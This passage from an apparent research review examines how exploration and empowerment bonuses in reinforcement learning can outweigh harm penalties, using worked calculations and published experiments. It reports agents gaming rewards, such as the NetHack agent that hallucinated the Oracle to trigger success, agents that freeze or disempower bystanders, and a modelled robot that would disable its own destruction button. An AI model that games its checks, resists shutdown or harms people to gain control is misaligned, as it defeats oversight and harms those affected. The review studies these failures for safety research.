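The drone with c = 0.5 also spent 86% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle than the ordinary one. On 100 maps, the gap between 82% and 89% could easily be chance. The gap between 82% and 99% is too large for that, though it could still reflect differences between training runs. Daubt and Redder did not compare their method with other safety methods, so a plain penalty for collisions might have worked as well. The ordinary drone had only an indirect incentive to avoid collisions, because a collision ended the episode.

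### Control at the expense of others

The formula for empowerment contains only the agent's own actions and observations. Breaking a vase or injuring a person lowers the bonus only if it leaves the agent with fewer options, and injuring a person who was in the agent's way can raise the bonus.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each controlled the torque at its own hinge and maximised its empowerment, meaning its influence over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. Neither was rewarded for dominating the other, and each treated the other's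 movements only as interference with its own control. The outcome depended on the gap in strength between them, which suggests that making one agent more capable while the others stay the same could make such conflicts worse.

When one pendulum instead maximised the other's empowerment, the one receiving help could get upright even when it was too weak to do so alone. But helping one agent can restrict others. In a simulated flock of 100, all the others maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader moved against the rest of the flock, who lined up with each other and gave up their own freedom of direction.

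### Helping a user and disempowering a bystander

An AI assistant that serves one person can have a similar effect on everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated environments for studying this effect. A user, a bystander and an assistant share a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, and when one of them arrives, that goal moves. The assistant learns to help the user, and its reward does not depend on how the bystander fares.

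Yang and colleagues count a bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant leaves it with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random. They look three steps ahead and use the mutual information for randomly chosen actions instead of searching for the maximum. They compared two objectives, maximising the user's empowerment and helping the user reach an inferred goal, at four levels of assistant capability. Each level had 100 generated layouts. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

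| What the assistant can do | User's empowerment | User's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Rates ranged from 27% to 96% across all conditions, but the 96% came from goal inference. With the empowerment objective, the highest rate was 56%, and the two most capable assistants had the lowest rates. The rise from 43% to 56% was not statistically significant, but the fall from 56% to 31% was.

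The assistants harmed the bystander in different ways. One that could only push boxes sometimes stayed on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. One that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing it didn't help the user. The most capable assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removes. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant that uses it may have less reason to freeze the bystander. If so, the low rate of 27% depends partly on how the assistant estimates empowerment, and a more accurate model of the bystander could change that rate.

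The comparison with a random assistant also makes the rates hard to interpret. Any loss counts under the definition, so an assistant whose side effects helped and hurt the bystander equally often would score about 50%. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander presumably does so sometimes, which lowers the standard for the trained assistant and may explain some of the apparent improvement at the highest level. The experiment does show that having more available actions need not increase harm steadily, and that the objective matters a great deal once the assistant is powerful. It did not vary how well the assistant optimises or how far ahead it plans.

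Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which agents had to collect a key before entering the goal. In 106 of these, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander, a far higher rate than in the main experiment. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward. The joint objective also requires the designer to know who the bystanders are and what they can do, and to decide how much each person counts.

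### Power as a direct aim

Arguments about power-seeking AI usually treat power as a means. An agent with almost any goal can do more with extra resources, and can do nothing once someone switches it off. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an agent can also seek power directly. Suppose an agent can get the same short-term reward in two regions but has more control in one of them. If it cares only about that reward, it has no preference between them, but if it also receives an empowerment bonus, it prefers the region where it has more control.

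For an agent with an explicit bonus, this follows from the definition. The bonus also grows with the agent's abilities, since each doubling of the number of outcomes it can choose between adds one bit. How much harm such an agent would do depends on whether the most empowering options are harmful and on the size of β relative to λ, so the argument alone does not establish it.

Hayashi and Takahashi make a stronger claim about agents without an added bonus. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. A related agent, Self-AIXI, learns by predicting its own actions. In their version, its objective includes a penalty for the distance between its current policy and the best one. They show that this penalty also appears, with a minus sign, in an approximate formula for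 empowerment:

approximate empowerment = mutual information − distance from the best policy

As the agent learns, the distance shrinks to zero and the approximate empowerment rises. They conclude that an ideal agent maximises empowerment just by learning to act well.

The formula does not seem to fully support the conclusion. When the distance reaches zero, the approximation equals the mutual information in the agent's current situation, but this does not show that the agent moves to situations where the mutual information is larger. The proof also assumes that the agent has unlimited computation and that the true environment is among those it considers. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments. The case that agents aim directly at power is therefore much stronger for those with an explicit empowerment bonus than for capable agents in general.

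### Rewarding human power instead

A possible reply is to keep the idea of empowerment and change whose power counts. But maximising a person's empowerment in bits can leave them unable to do anything they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove this with a robot that chooses between two settings for a person with four possible goals and three time steps:

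- In the first, the person can flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each step. The robot blocks all four goals. The person has eight choices three times over, worth 3·log₂ 8 = 9 bits.
- In the second, the switches do nothing, but the person can reach any of the goals. There are 13 possible histories (four goals, each reached at one of three steps, or no goal at all), worth log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits.

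A robot that maximises the person's empowerment picks the useless switches. Adding switches or time can make the gap arbitrarily large. The two measures also differ in less contrived cases. In 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal, the researchers ranked states by empowerment and by a score that rises with the ability to reach goals. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.58.

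Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore define power by what people can achieve. For each goal that person h might have, C is the discounted probability that they would reach it if they tried. Their power is

I_h = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ is above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which favours reliable options. A certain goal adds 1 to the sum, while two goals with even chances add only ¼ each. The robot does not need to know which goal the person actually has.

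They then combine people's power in a way that gives most weight to those with least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I_h)

Here the sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, P falls to about −0.09, although the total is the same. With ξ = 3, taking one person from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain in power for up to seven others who start with 1 bit. The formula protects a bystander much more strongly than adding up everyone's empowerment does, provided the robot includes the bystander in the sum.

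Heitzig and Potham work out what a robot with this objective would do in several simple situations. If people give a mistaken order 10% of the time, it might ask for one confirmation before acting. It would usually let people pause it, unless it expected them to pause it too often or to lose too much without its help. But in most cases it would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. They also warn that the robot might gain more power for itself than for people, or give people false beliefs about one another when those beliefs help them reach their goals.

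These results come from mathematical models, and Heitzig and Potham leave tests of the approach to later work. The robot would need an accurate model of how people behave and a good list of the goals they might have. A harm counts only if it makes some goal on the list harder to reach, so leaving a goal off the list has the same effect as a gap in a cost function. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, add that an agent maximising people's ability to reach goals can game the choice of which goals to count. They do not claim that either measure of power is a safe objective by itself.

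## How an added bonus outbids a harm penalty

An empowerment bonus can stay the same for as long as the agent runs, while a count-based bonus shrinks with each visit to a state. This difference affects how much harm each bonus can lead the agent to cause. That amount is easy to calculate for an agent that looks only one step ahead.

Suppose the agent stands next to a harmful state. It can step in, or stay where it is and earn nothing. Each entry costs λc, and the nth entry earns a count-based bonus of β/√n. The agent goes in as long as

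β/√n > λc

and so it stops after about

(β/λc)² entries.

With β = 1 and λc = 0.1, that is about 100 entries. With λc = 0.2, it is about 25.

| Penalty per entry (λc) | Harmful entries | Total bonus | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 38.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 18.6 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 8.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |

The agent gains net reward in every row, because the bonus for early entries is far larger than the penalty and only the last entry breaks even. The square makes the result sensitive to the weights, so setting β three times too high produces nine times as many harmful entries. The figure applies separately to each harmful state with its own visit count.

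The agent usually has better options than standing still. If it can also visit a safe state that pays the same kind of bonus, it enters the harmful state only when β/√n − λc is greater than β/√m, where n and m count visits to the harmful and safe states. With β = 1 and λc = 0.1, it enters the harmful state about 25 times by its 100th visit to the safe state and about 83 times by its 10,000th. The number approaches 100 as the safe state loses its novelty, so the safe alternative delays the harm but doesn't prevent much of it.

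Task reward also changes the total. If the safe option gives a reward of 0.1 per step, the agent stops after about 25 harmful entries, just as if the penalty had doubled. If the harmful state gives that reward instead, it cancels the penalty, and any bonus above zero keeps the agent returning.

### Bonuses that keep paying

When a bonus is the same on every visit, the agent either stays away or keeps returning indefinitely. A prediction-error bonus for a fair coin toss averages at least 0.25, however often the agent watches. With β = 1 and a penalty of 0.1, each visit therefore adds at least 0.15 to the agent's total reward on average. With a penalty of 0.3, the agent has no reason to return once it predicts the coin as well as possible.

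Viteri and colleagues find a similar difference in their alarm environment. The total from a count-based bonus of 1/√(N + 1) grows without limit under every policy, but its average per step falls to zero. Surprise and empowerment bonuses keep a positive average as long as the display stays active. A fixed harm penalty on every step would therefore eventually outweigh the count-based bonus, but it would outweigh the other two only if it were larger than their average. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* also warns that a persistent bonus can bias the trained policy away from the best one for the task.

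Some designers renew the bonus on purpose. The method in *Never Give Up* (2020) rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has already reached in the current episode, and it clears its memory of them when the next episode begins. It multiplies this reward by a factor for lifelong novelty, but the effect of that factor vanishes over time, while the per-episode reward remains. If a bonus renewed each episode followed the 1/√n schedule, the agent in the example could make 100 harmful entries in every sufficiently long episode, or 100,000 over 1,000 such episodes.

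Dyna-Q+, an algorithm from 1990, gives the agent a larger bonus for trying an action the longer that action has gone untried, so that the agent detects changes in the environment. The bonus is κ√τ, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action and κ is a weight. With κ = 0.01, the bonus overtakes a penalty of 0.1 after 100 steps and a penalty of 0.2 after 400. Raising the penalty to any finite value makes the harmful visits rarer but doesn't end them.

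### What the one-step calculation leaves out

A learning agent acts on value estimates that include past bonuses. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, point out that the bonus for reaching a new area stays in these estimates after the area is no longer new. Agents therefore tend to explore too much and can get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states. In the example above, an agent that moves its estimate 10% of the way towards each new bonus would make about 110 harmful entries instead of 100. This excess is small, but the estimates for nearby states also include the old bonuses, which can keep drawing the agent back to the area.

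The calculation also leaves out what lies beyond the harmful state. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) explains that returning to rarely visited states can be useful because they can border unexplored territory. If a harmful doorway leads to a room worth 5 in discounted bonuses, a penalty of 1 does not keep the agent out, even when the doorway is no longer novel. Looking ahead can also reduce harm if the agent learns that the doorway leads to further penalties or a dead end.

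A third simplification is that the agent knows the penalty before its first entry, whereas agents usually learn about penalties by incurring them. If a penalty of 5 follows one entry in 50, it averages 0.1 per entry, and an agent that knew this average would still enter about 100 times and cause about two severe harms. An agent that has to learn the average from experience may underestimate it for a long time.

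Finally, the calculation assumes that the agent can always come back. If each entry has a 1% chance of causing something irreversible, the chance of that happening at least once is about 22% after 25 entries and about 63% after 100.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general result about irreversible harm. They consider asymptotically optimal agents, whose performance in any computable environment eventually approaches the best possible from wherever they have ended up. To guarantee this, an agent must keep trying everything, because an option that was bad before may have become good. They show that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable chances to cause it. The agent therefore either gets destroyed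 or loses the ability to destroy itself, which they call incapacitation.

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, the size of the harm penalty makes no difference. But the result depends on the optimality guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that gives up on a harmful state after 100 entries, though such an agent may miss a later change that makes the state worth visiting. The definition of optimality also counts an agent in a trap as optimal, since no policy can do better from inside the trap.

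### Why danger can attract a curious agent

So far the harmful state has been an ordinary state with a penalty added. In practice, dangerous states may earn a larger bonus than safe ones, because agents have spent less time in them. Burda and colleagues saw behaviour consistent with this in agents trained with random network distillation, which gives a high bonus for unfamiliar observations. Once an agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often settled into interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*.

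"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that dangerous states may be rare in the agent's past experience because they are hard to reach. If the bonus is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, a state visited once has ten times the bonus of a state visited 100 times. In one recorded episode, eight spikes in the bonus coincided with narrow escapes from an enemy and four with the loss of a life.

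If this explanation is right, a harm penalty also preserves the novelty of what it discourages. In the worked example, the agent stops when the bonus has fallen to the level of the penalty, and the bonus remains at that level as long as the agent stays away. Any later increase in β or decrease in λ makes the agent return.

The evidence comes from observing how trained agents behaved. Burda and colleagues did not test their explanation or measure how often the dancing led to death, and these agents had no separate harm penalty. An agent skilled at jumping over skulls can also spend a lot of time near danger while doing little harm.

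Death can become attractive to an agent because it is easy to reach rather than because it is rare. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (2022) describes a method that trains a neural network to supply the rewards for a series of increasingly complex skills. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent first learned to run its life counter down to zero. Random exploration loses lives very easily, and once the agent had reached zero lives, all later examples of states to reward also had zero lives.

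*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) reports a small experiment in a grid world with lava, which ended the episode, and ice, on which agents slipped at random. Each agent ran for five rounds of 10,000 steps. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but it often slipped into lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. The agent rewarded for empowerment never died because it stayed at the start. An agent rewarded with the sum of the two bonuses explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death.

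In theory, an information-gain bonus should fade once the agent has learned the odds of slipping, but Mantiuk and colleagues found that in practice the bonus often failed to distinguish what the agent could learn from what was random. Combining the bonuses helped less for a second type of agent, which learned its own representation of the grid from images. In this part of the study, lava ended the episode but carried no other penalty, so the deaths show how strongly curiosity drew the agent into danger, but not how large a penalty would have stopped it.

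### When game over costs little

Another reason for danger to attract an agent is that death may cost it very little future bonus. In an episodic setting, the return stops at game over, so an agent that dies loses every bonus it could still have earned. Burda and colleagues instead let the intrinsic return continue into the next game. If V is the discounted bonus that the agent can still expect, death costs it

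V(alive) with episodic returns

V(alive) − γ·V(restart) with non-episodic returns

Suppose an agent at the edge of the explored area can earn a bonus of 0.1 per step indefinitely, with γ = 0.99. The discounted value of staying alive is then 10. An agent that dies loses all of this if returns are episodic. If returns are non-episodic, it loses about 4 when it must replay 50 steps without a bonus to get back, and only about 0.6 when it must replay five.

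Burda and colleagues defend non-episodic returns for the exploration bonus with the example of Alice, a player who tries a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. She will probably fail and have to start again. If a game over reduced all her future returns to zero, she might be too cautious to try. As far as her curiosity is concerned, though, a game over only means replaying the opening, which is boring. In experiments without task reward, agents with non-episodic returns found more rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* than agents with episodic returns. When the task reward was added, these agents still found more rooms, but the two groups had about the same average score.

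"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" kept the task reward episodic, meaning that returns stop at game over. Otherwise an agent could find a reward near the start, die on purpose, and collect it again repeatedly. A designer who adds a harm penalty must also decide whether to make it episodic. Burda and colleagues note in their large-scale study of curiosity that an agent with negative rewards tries to end the episode as quickly as possible. If the penalties stop at game over and the exploration bonuses do not, the agent can avoid later penalties by dying, while losing little of its bonus. None of these experiments combined such penalties and bonuses, so this is an inference from how the returns add up.

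Non-episodic returns are reasonable in a simulator, where a restart undoes the damage. But a robot trained with them will underestimate how bad it is to break itself or injure someone, which a restart can't undo.

### When a boring restart keeps the agent alive

The same mechanism can also discourage death. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone, with no task reward and no signal that a game had ended. Death was then just another transition, which an agent had reason to avoid only if what followed was easy to predict. It usually was, because dying returned the agent to the beginning of the game, which it had seen many times. The agents therefore learned to stay alive.

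In *Breakout*, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The longer the agent keeps the ball in play, the more complicated the pattern of remaining bricks becomes, and the more reward it can earn from prediction errors. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the familiar full wall. An agent trained on curiosity alone therefore learned to keep playing, and its score rose as a by-product.

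Curiosity discourages an agent from dying if the place where it restarts is less novel than the place where it might die, as in *Breakout*, where the start is familiar. A game that generated a new level after every death would presumably encourage dying. Even a familiar restart discourages only the harms that trigger it. An agent that knocks over a vase and continues the episode loses no novelty, and may gain some because the broken pieces are new to it.

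### A direct comparison in two gridworlds

In *Getting Priorities Right*, Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022) tested how curiosity competes with an agent's need to maintain its energy and health. Each move uses 0.1 units of energy. Some squares restore energy, health or both, and others drain them. In the smaller environment, a 7 × 7 grid, the worst square takes away 1 unit of energy and 9 of health, and the best restores 3 of each. The larger environment is a 7 × 20 grid with more hazards. In both, the agent starts in an isolated corner, with three attractive squares outside it.

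The researchers compared two ways of combining these objectives with a curiosity bonus. One was the linear sum:

V = Σ Wₖ·Vₖ

Here Vₖ is the agent's expected discounted return on objective k, and Wₖ is a fixed weight. The other, called C-MORE, is a prioritised soft minimum, which gives most weight to whichever objective is doing worst relative to its target:

V = −Σ exp(−(Vₖ − cₖ))

The constant cₖ, which is unrelated to the cost c, sets the target. Al-Husaini and Rolf used 5 for energy, 5 for health and 0 for curiosity. When energy and curiosity are both at 0, an extra unit of energy improves the total about 148 times as much as a unit of curiosity. Once energy reaches 5, the two count equally.

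The formula also limits how much energy loss curiosity can offset. Raising curiosity from 0 to any level adds less than 1 to the total. If energy is at 5, losing one unit subtracts about 1.7, so no amount of curiosity can make up for it. Curiosity can offset a loss of at most about 0.7 units. An agent with more energy can give up more of it for curiosity, which a strict priority for energy would not allow.

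Each method ran ten times for 100,000 steps in four cases. In two cases, the researchers added energy and health into a single self-maintenance total, and in the other two they kept them separate. The table gives the share of steps during which each total was significantly below zero:

| Grid and total | Linear sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|
| Small, energy and health combined | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Small, energy | 96.5% | 1.7% |
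| Small, health | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Large, energy and health combined | 91.4% | 2.2% |
| Large, energy | 96.8% | 9.9% |
| Large, health | 57.5% | 2.2% |

C-MORE, the safer method, explored at least as much as the linear sum. On the small grid, it found the attractive squares faster and more consistently. On the large grid, the two explored about equally well, though the linear agent had trouble finding the third square.

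The most dramatic figures are for energy, which the agent uses whenever it moves. The small grid resets every 100 steps, so an agent that never stops walking uses 10 units between resets. On that grid, the linear agent's energy total was negative for nearly the whole run, while its health total was negative for only 6.8% of steps. Walking may therefore account for much of the apparent recklessness there. The health figure of 57.5% on the large grid is better evidence that the bonus led the agent to accept damage.

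The comparison also favours C-MORE because Al-Husaini and Rolf set its targets by hand, thereby specifying how much self-maintenance was enough, and tried only one setting of the linear sum. A linear agent with a much smaller weight on curiosity might have kept its totals positive too. They acknowledge that they tested a limited range of priority constants and only one type of bonus.

That bonus depends on 1 − n/t, where n is the number of visits to a state and t is the number of steps so far, unlike the bonus in the (β/λc)² calculation. An agent that divides its time evenly among 40 squares keeps this quantity at 0.975 however long it runs, so the bonus never fades to zero. The linear agent's long stretches below zero are what one would expect from such a bonus, and a count-based bonus might have let the agent recover.

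The size of the bonus is uncertain as well. The published formula, with N as the number of states, is

bonus = 5·arctan(6N·(1 − n/t) + 15)

With these constants, the formula gives every state a value between about 7.5 and 7.9, whatever its history. But Al-Husaini and Rolf report periods when the curiosity total was negative, which is impossible with these values. The experiments probably used different constants, and without knowing them, nobody can calculate how large a penalty the linear agent would have needed.

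## What changes as agents grow more capable

The exploration bonus for entering a harmful state shrinks as the agent revisits it, so the harm penalty should have more influence as the agent gains experience. But a more capable agent can also reach new states, where the bonus has not yet shrunk, and plan for more distant rewards. The experimental evidence is indirect because none of the closest experiments varies an agent's capability while keeping both an exploration bonus and a harm penalty fixed.

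### More hazards within reach

The one-step agent described earlier enters a single harmful state about (β/λc)² times before its count-based bonus falls to the level of the penalty. If a more capable agent can reach N such states, each with its own visit count, the total is

N·(β/λc)²

With β = 1 and λc = 0.1, one hazard leads to 100 harmful entries and ten hazards lead to 1,000. To keep the total constant as the number of hazards, N, grows, the designer has to raise the penalty in proportion to √N, so 100 hazards need ten times the penalty that one does. This scaling stops applying once λc exceeds β, the bonus for a first visit, because the one-step agent then enters no hazards, however many it can reach.

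The formula assumes that the agent has time to visit every harmful state until it is no longer novel. Suppose instead that the agent has 10,000 steps, that one in ten of the states it can reach is harmful, and that it always moves to the state with the highest reward after the penalty. The weights are unchanged, and each entry into a harmful state has a 1% chance of doing something irreversible.

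| States within reach | Harmful entries | Share of all steps | Chance of irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 harmful, 9 safe | 59 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 10 harmful, 90 safe | 260 | 2.6% | 93% |
| 100 harmful, 900 safe | 600 | 6.0% | 99.8% |

With ten states, most of the novelty soon wears off, and the penalty then keeps the agent away from the hazard. With 1,000 states, every state is still fairly new at the end of the run, so the penalty makes much less difference. As the number of states grows, the harmful share of steps approaches 10%, the same share as for an agent that ignored the penalty.

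This result depends on hazards multiplying as fast as safe places. If a new ability mostly opens up safe places, their novelty draws the agent away from the hazards. Greater reach does not always increase harm in practice either. In the Disempower-Grid experiments, the assistants with the most powerful actions harmed the bystander least often when they maximised the user's empowerment.

Skill can also make each entry less harmful, but the agent then has less reason to stay away. Halving c halves the penalty, so an agent with unlimited time makes four times as many harmful entries, each half as bad, and does twice as much harm in total. With a time limit, total harm can fall instead. In the middle row of the table, halving c raises the number of harmful entries from 260 to about 460, and total harm falls by about a tenth. Whether greater skill reduces total harm therefore depends on how long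 the agent runs and how much else it has to explore.

### Looking further ahead

A longer planning horizon matters most when a single harmful act brings a lasting bonus. Suppose that an act costs a penalty of 1, once, and permanently doubles the number of outcomes the agent can choose between. Its empowerment rises by one bit, so it gains β at every later step. With β = 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the gain depends on how many steps ahead the agent looks:

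- Over 50 steps, the extra bonus is worth about 0.49, and the agent leaves the act alone.
- Over 200 steps, it is worth about 1.8, and the agent accepts the penalty.

The reward is the same in both cases. The agent has only become better at working out which actions earn the most reward. Looking further ahead can also prevent harm if the penalty lasts longer than the bonus. Suppose an act earns a one-off novelty bonus of 1, followed by a penalty of 0.01 at every later step. An agent that looks 50 steps ahead goes ahead with the act, while one that looks 200 steps ahead refrains.

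### Training on more experience

In an early test of an exploration bonus at larger scale, Burda and colleagues (2018) trained agents with random network distillation on *Montezuma's Revenge*, running between 32 and 1,024 copies of the game at once. More copies would normally give the network that predicts the target more frames to learn from, making the bonus fade sooner, so the researchers trained that network on only as many frames as 32 copies would supply. The policy still learned from every frame.

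Agents with a memory averaged 10,070 points with 1,024 copies and 7,570 with 32 copies, even after the 32-copy agents had extra training time. However, one 32-copy run visited all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500 points, the highest single score reported for this comparison. On average, more experience made agents better at finding and using a bonus that faded at a set rate.

This experiment comes close to varying capability with the bonus fixed, but it had no harm penalty, and the researchers measured points rather than deaths. Still, the way they kept the bonus from fading too quickly is relevant to harm. With 1,024 copies, the network learned from about one frame in 32. If something harmful had attracted these agents, they could have entered it roughly 32 times as often for the same loss of novelty. Fading protects against harm only if designers allow it, and they have a reason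 to prevent it, since a bonus that disappears too soon stops guiding the agent to new places.

Lengthening the horizon for the bonus, by raising its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, helped agents without a task reward find more rooms but hurt the performance of agents that also had one. Burda and colleagues describe one obstacle that their agents almost never got past. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and two locked doors block the final room. To save keys for those doors, the agent must leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. An agent that planned better could solve this, and would then face any hazards behind the last two doors.

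### Variety levels off while control grows

A bonus for variety and a bonus for control should behave differently as an agent gains experience. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) compared 24 adults, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and several kinds of artificial agent on both variety and control. All of them played Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft in which players gather food, make tools and fight monsters.

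The people played for up to 20 minutes with no objective or visible score. The trained agents started from scratch and had a million steps each, with 13 runs of each kind. One kind earned a bonus for visiting varied states, another a bonus for novelty, and a third a reward for achievements such as making a pickaxe. A fourth kind acted at random.

Lidayan and colleagues measured variety as the entropy of the states a player had visited:

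H = −Σ p(s)·log p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of visits that went to state s. For empowerment, the researchers recorded what each action had led to in each state, calculated how much control the actions gave the player, and added up the results for all states. They treated actions the player had never tried as having unpredictable effects.

In all groups, variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. People gained less information per episode as they used up the easiest discoveries. This is what one would expect if novelty runs out but control can keep growing.

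But Lidayan and colleagues added up empowerment across all states, whereas an agent with an empowerment bonus would be rewarded only for the state it is in. Their total can rise when the player visits another state or learns what a familiar action does, even if no single state gives more control than before. They did not train an agent on empowerment because calculating it took too much computation.

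The experiment also gave no agent both an exploration bonus and a harm penalty. The agents rewarded for achievements lost 0.1 in reward whenever their health dropped, while the agents with exploration bonuses lost nothing for being hurt. The agents rewarded for variety ended with less variety, by this measure, than the other trained agents. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the variety bonus rewarded meaningless differences in what the agents observed.

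One proposal is to combine the two objectives, using variety to guide exploration early in training and empowerment later. This may well produce agents that explore better. But if the harm penalty is fixed, the variety bonus, which fades, would be replaced by a lasting empowerment bonus when the agent is most skilled at earning it.

### The hallucinated oracle

In the calculations so far, a bonus causes harm by outweighing the penalty. An agent can also learn skills from the bonus and then use them to exploit another part of the reward. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example in *Motif*, where they trained agents to play *NetHack*, a game in which the player descends through a dungeon of randomly generated levels.

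The game prints short messages about events, such as a door opening or a monster dying. Klissarov and colleagues showed pairs of messages to the language model Llama 2 and asked which suggested better play. A separate network then learned to give each message a score r that matched these choices. The bonus for a message was

r/N³ if r was at or above the median, and 0 otherwise

where N is the number of times the message had appeared in the current episode. The second appearance earned an eighth as much as the first, and the tenth a thousandth. Llama 2 favoured messages about opening doors, finding hidden passages and killing monsters, so the bonus encouraged both exploration and fighting. Agents trained on this bonus alone achieved higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself.

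The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down, for a reward of 50. Agents trained on the task reward alone made no meaningful progress, and neither did agents with a bonus from random network distillation. An agent with both the task reward and the language-model bonus succeeded about 30% of the time. Yet it almost never went past the first level. It had learned another way to trigger the reward:

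1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold, a monster containing a hallucinogen, turns up.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which starts a hallucination.
3. Find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if it attacks first.
4. Stay alive in the hope that the hallucination makes this monster look like the Oracle.

The program that checked for success tested only whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle, so it counted the hallucination as a success.

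Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to bad behaviour together. They attribute this to the bonus giving the agent new capabilities that it could use to exploit the task reward. An agent trained on the task reward alone never discovered how to perform the trick, even though the trick would have been rewarded.

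A small change to the bonus prevented this. The researchers reworded the instructions to Llama 2, for example by calling the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asking the model to comment on its uncertainty. The meaning was nearly the same, but the agent trained on the new bonus learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. In another test, they kept the original wording and counted only successes without hallucination. The agent could still complete the task, though less often. Adding such a bonus therefore does not always lead to cheating, but two bonuses that look almost identical to a designer can have very different effects.

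None of these agents had a harm penalty. A penalty would have discouraged the trick only if someone had thought to list eating mold or hallucinating as a harm. The language model ranked some harmful acts very low, including kicking a pet kitten, but the bonus formula turned every score below the median into zero, so the agent neither gained nor lost anything from such acts.

The bonus still reduced one kind of harm. Players of *NetHack* start with a pet, and killing it earns points and stops it from taking kills that the player could have scored. Agents trained on the game score killed their pet 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% (plus or minus about 25 percentage points) for agents trained on the bonus. When the researchers instead asked Llama 2 to favour combat, the bonus encouraged attacks on the pet.

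Agents with similar fighting skills also differed in how much risk they took. Agents trained on the bonus alone gained experience, killed more monsters and stayed alive longer. Those trained on both the bonus and the game score used similar skills to go deeper and collect more gold, but they died sooner. The score gave them a reason to take more risks with the survival skills they had learned from the bonus.

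The size of the language model also mattered. Agents completed the Oracle task much more consistently with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than with the 7- or 13-billion versions. But the results do not separate real successes from hallucinated ones, and the 70-billion version with the original wording was the one that led to the trick, so much of the improvement may have come from better cheating. The comparison also does not test a stronger agent under the same bonus, because a larger language model changes the bonus itself.

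Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the episode in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases of unexpected AI behaviour, and suggest that the bonus made the agent much more competent and its search more powerful. If that is right, a designer cannot judge a bonus only by the behaviour it rewards, because the agent can use the skills it learns from the bonus to pursue any other objective it has.

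### Stronger agents without an exploration bonus

Agents can exploit a badly specified reward without any exploration bonus. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave agents rewards that only approximated what the designers wanted. They varied the agents' capability by changing neural network size, training length, action precision and observation accuracy. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true objective.

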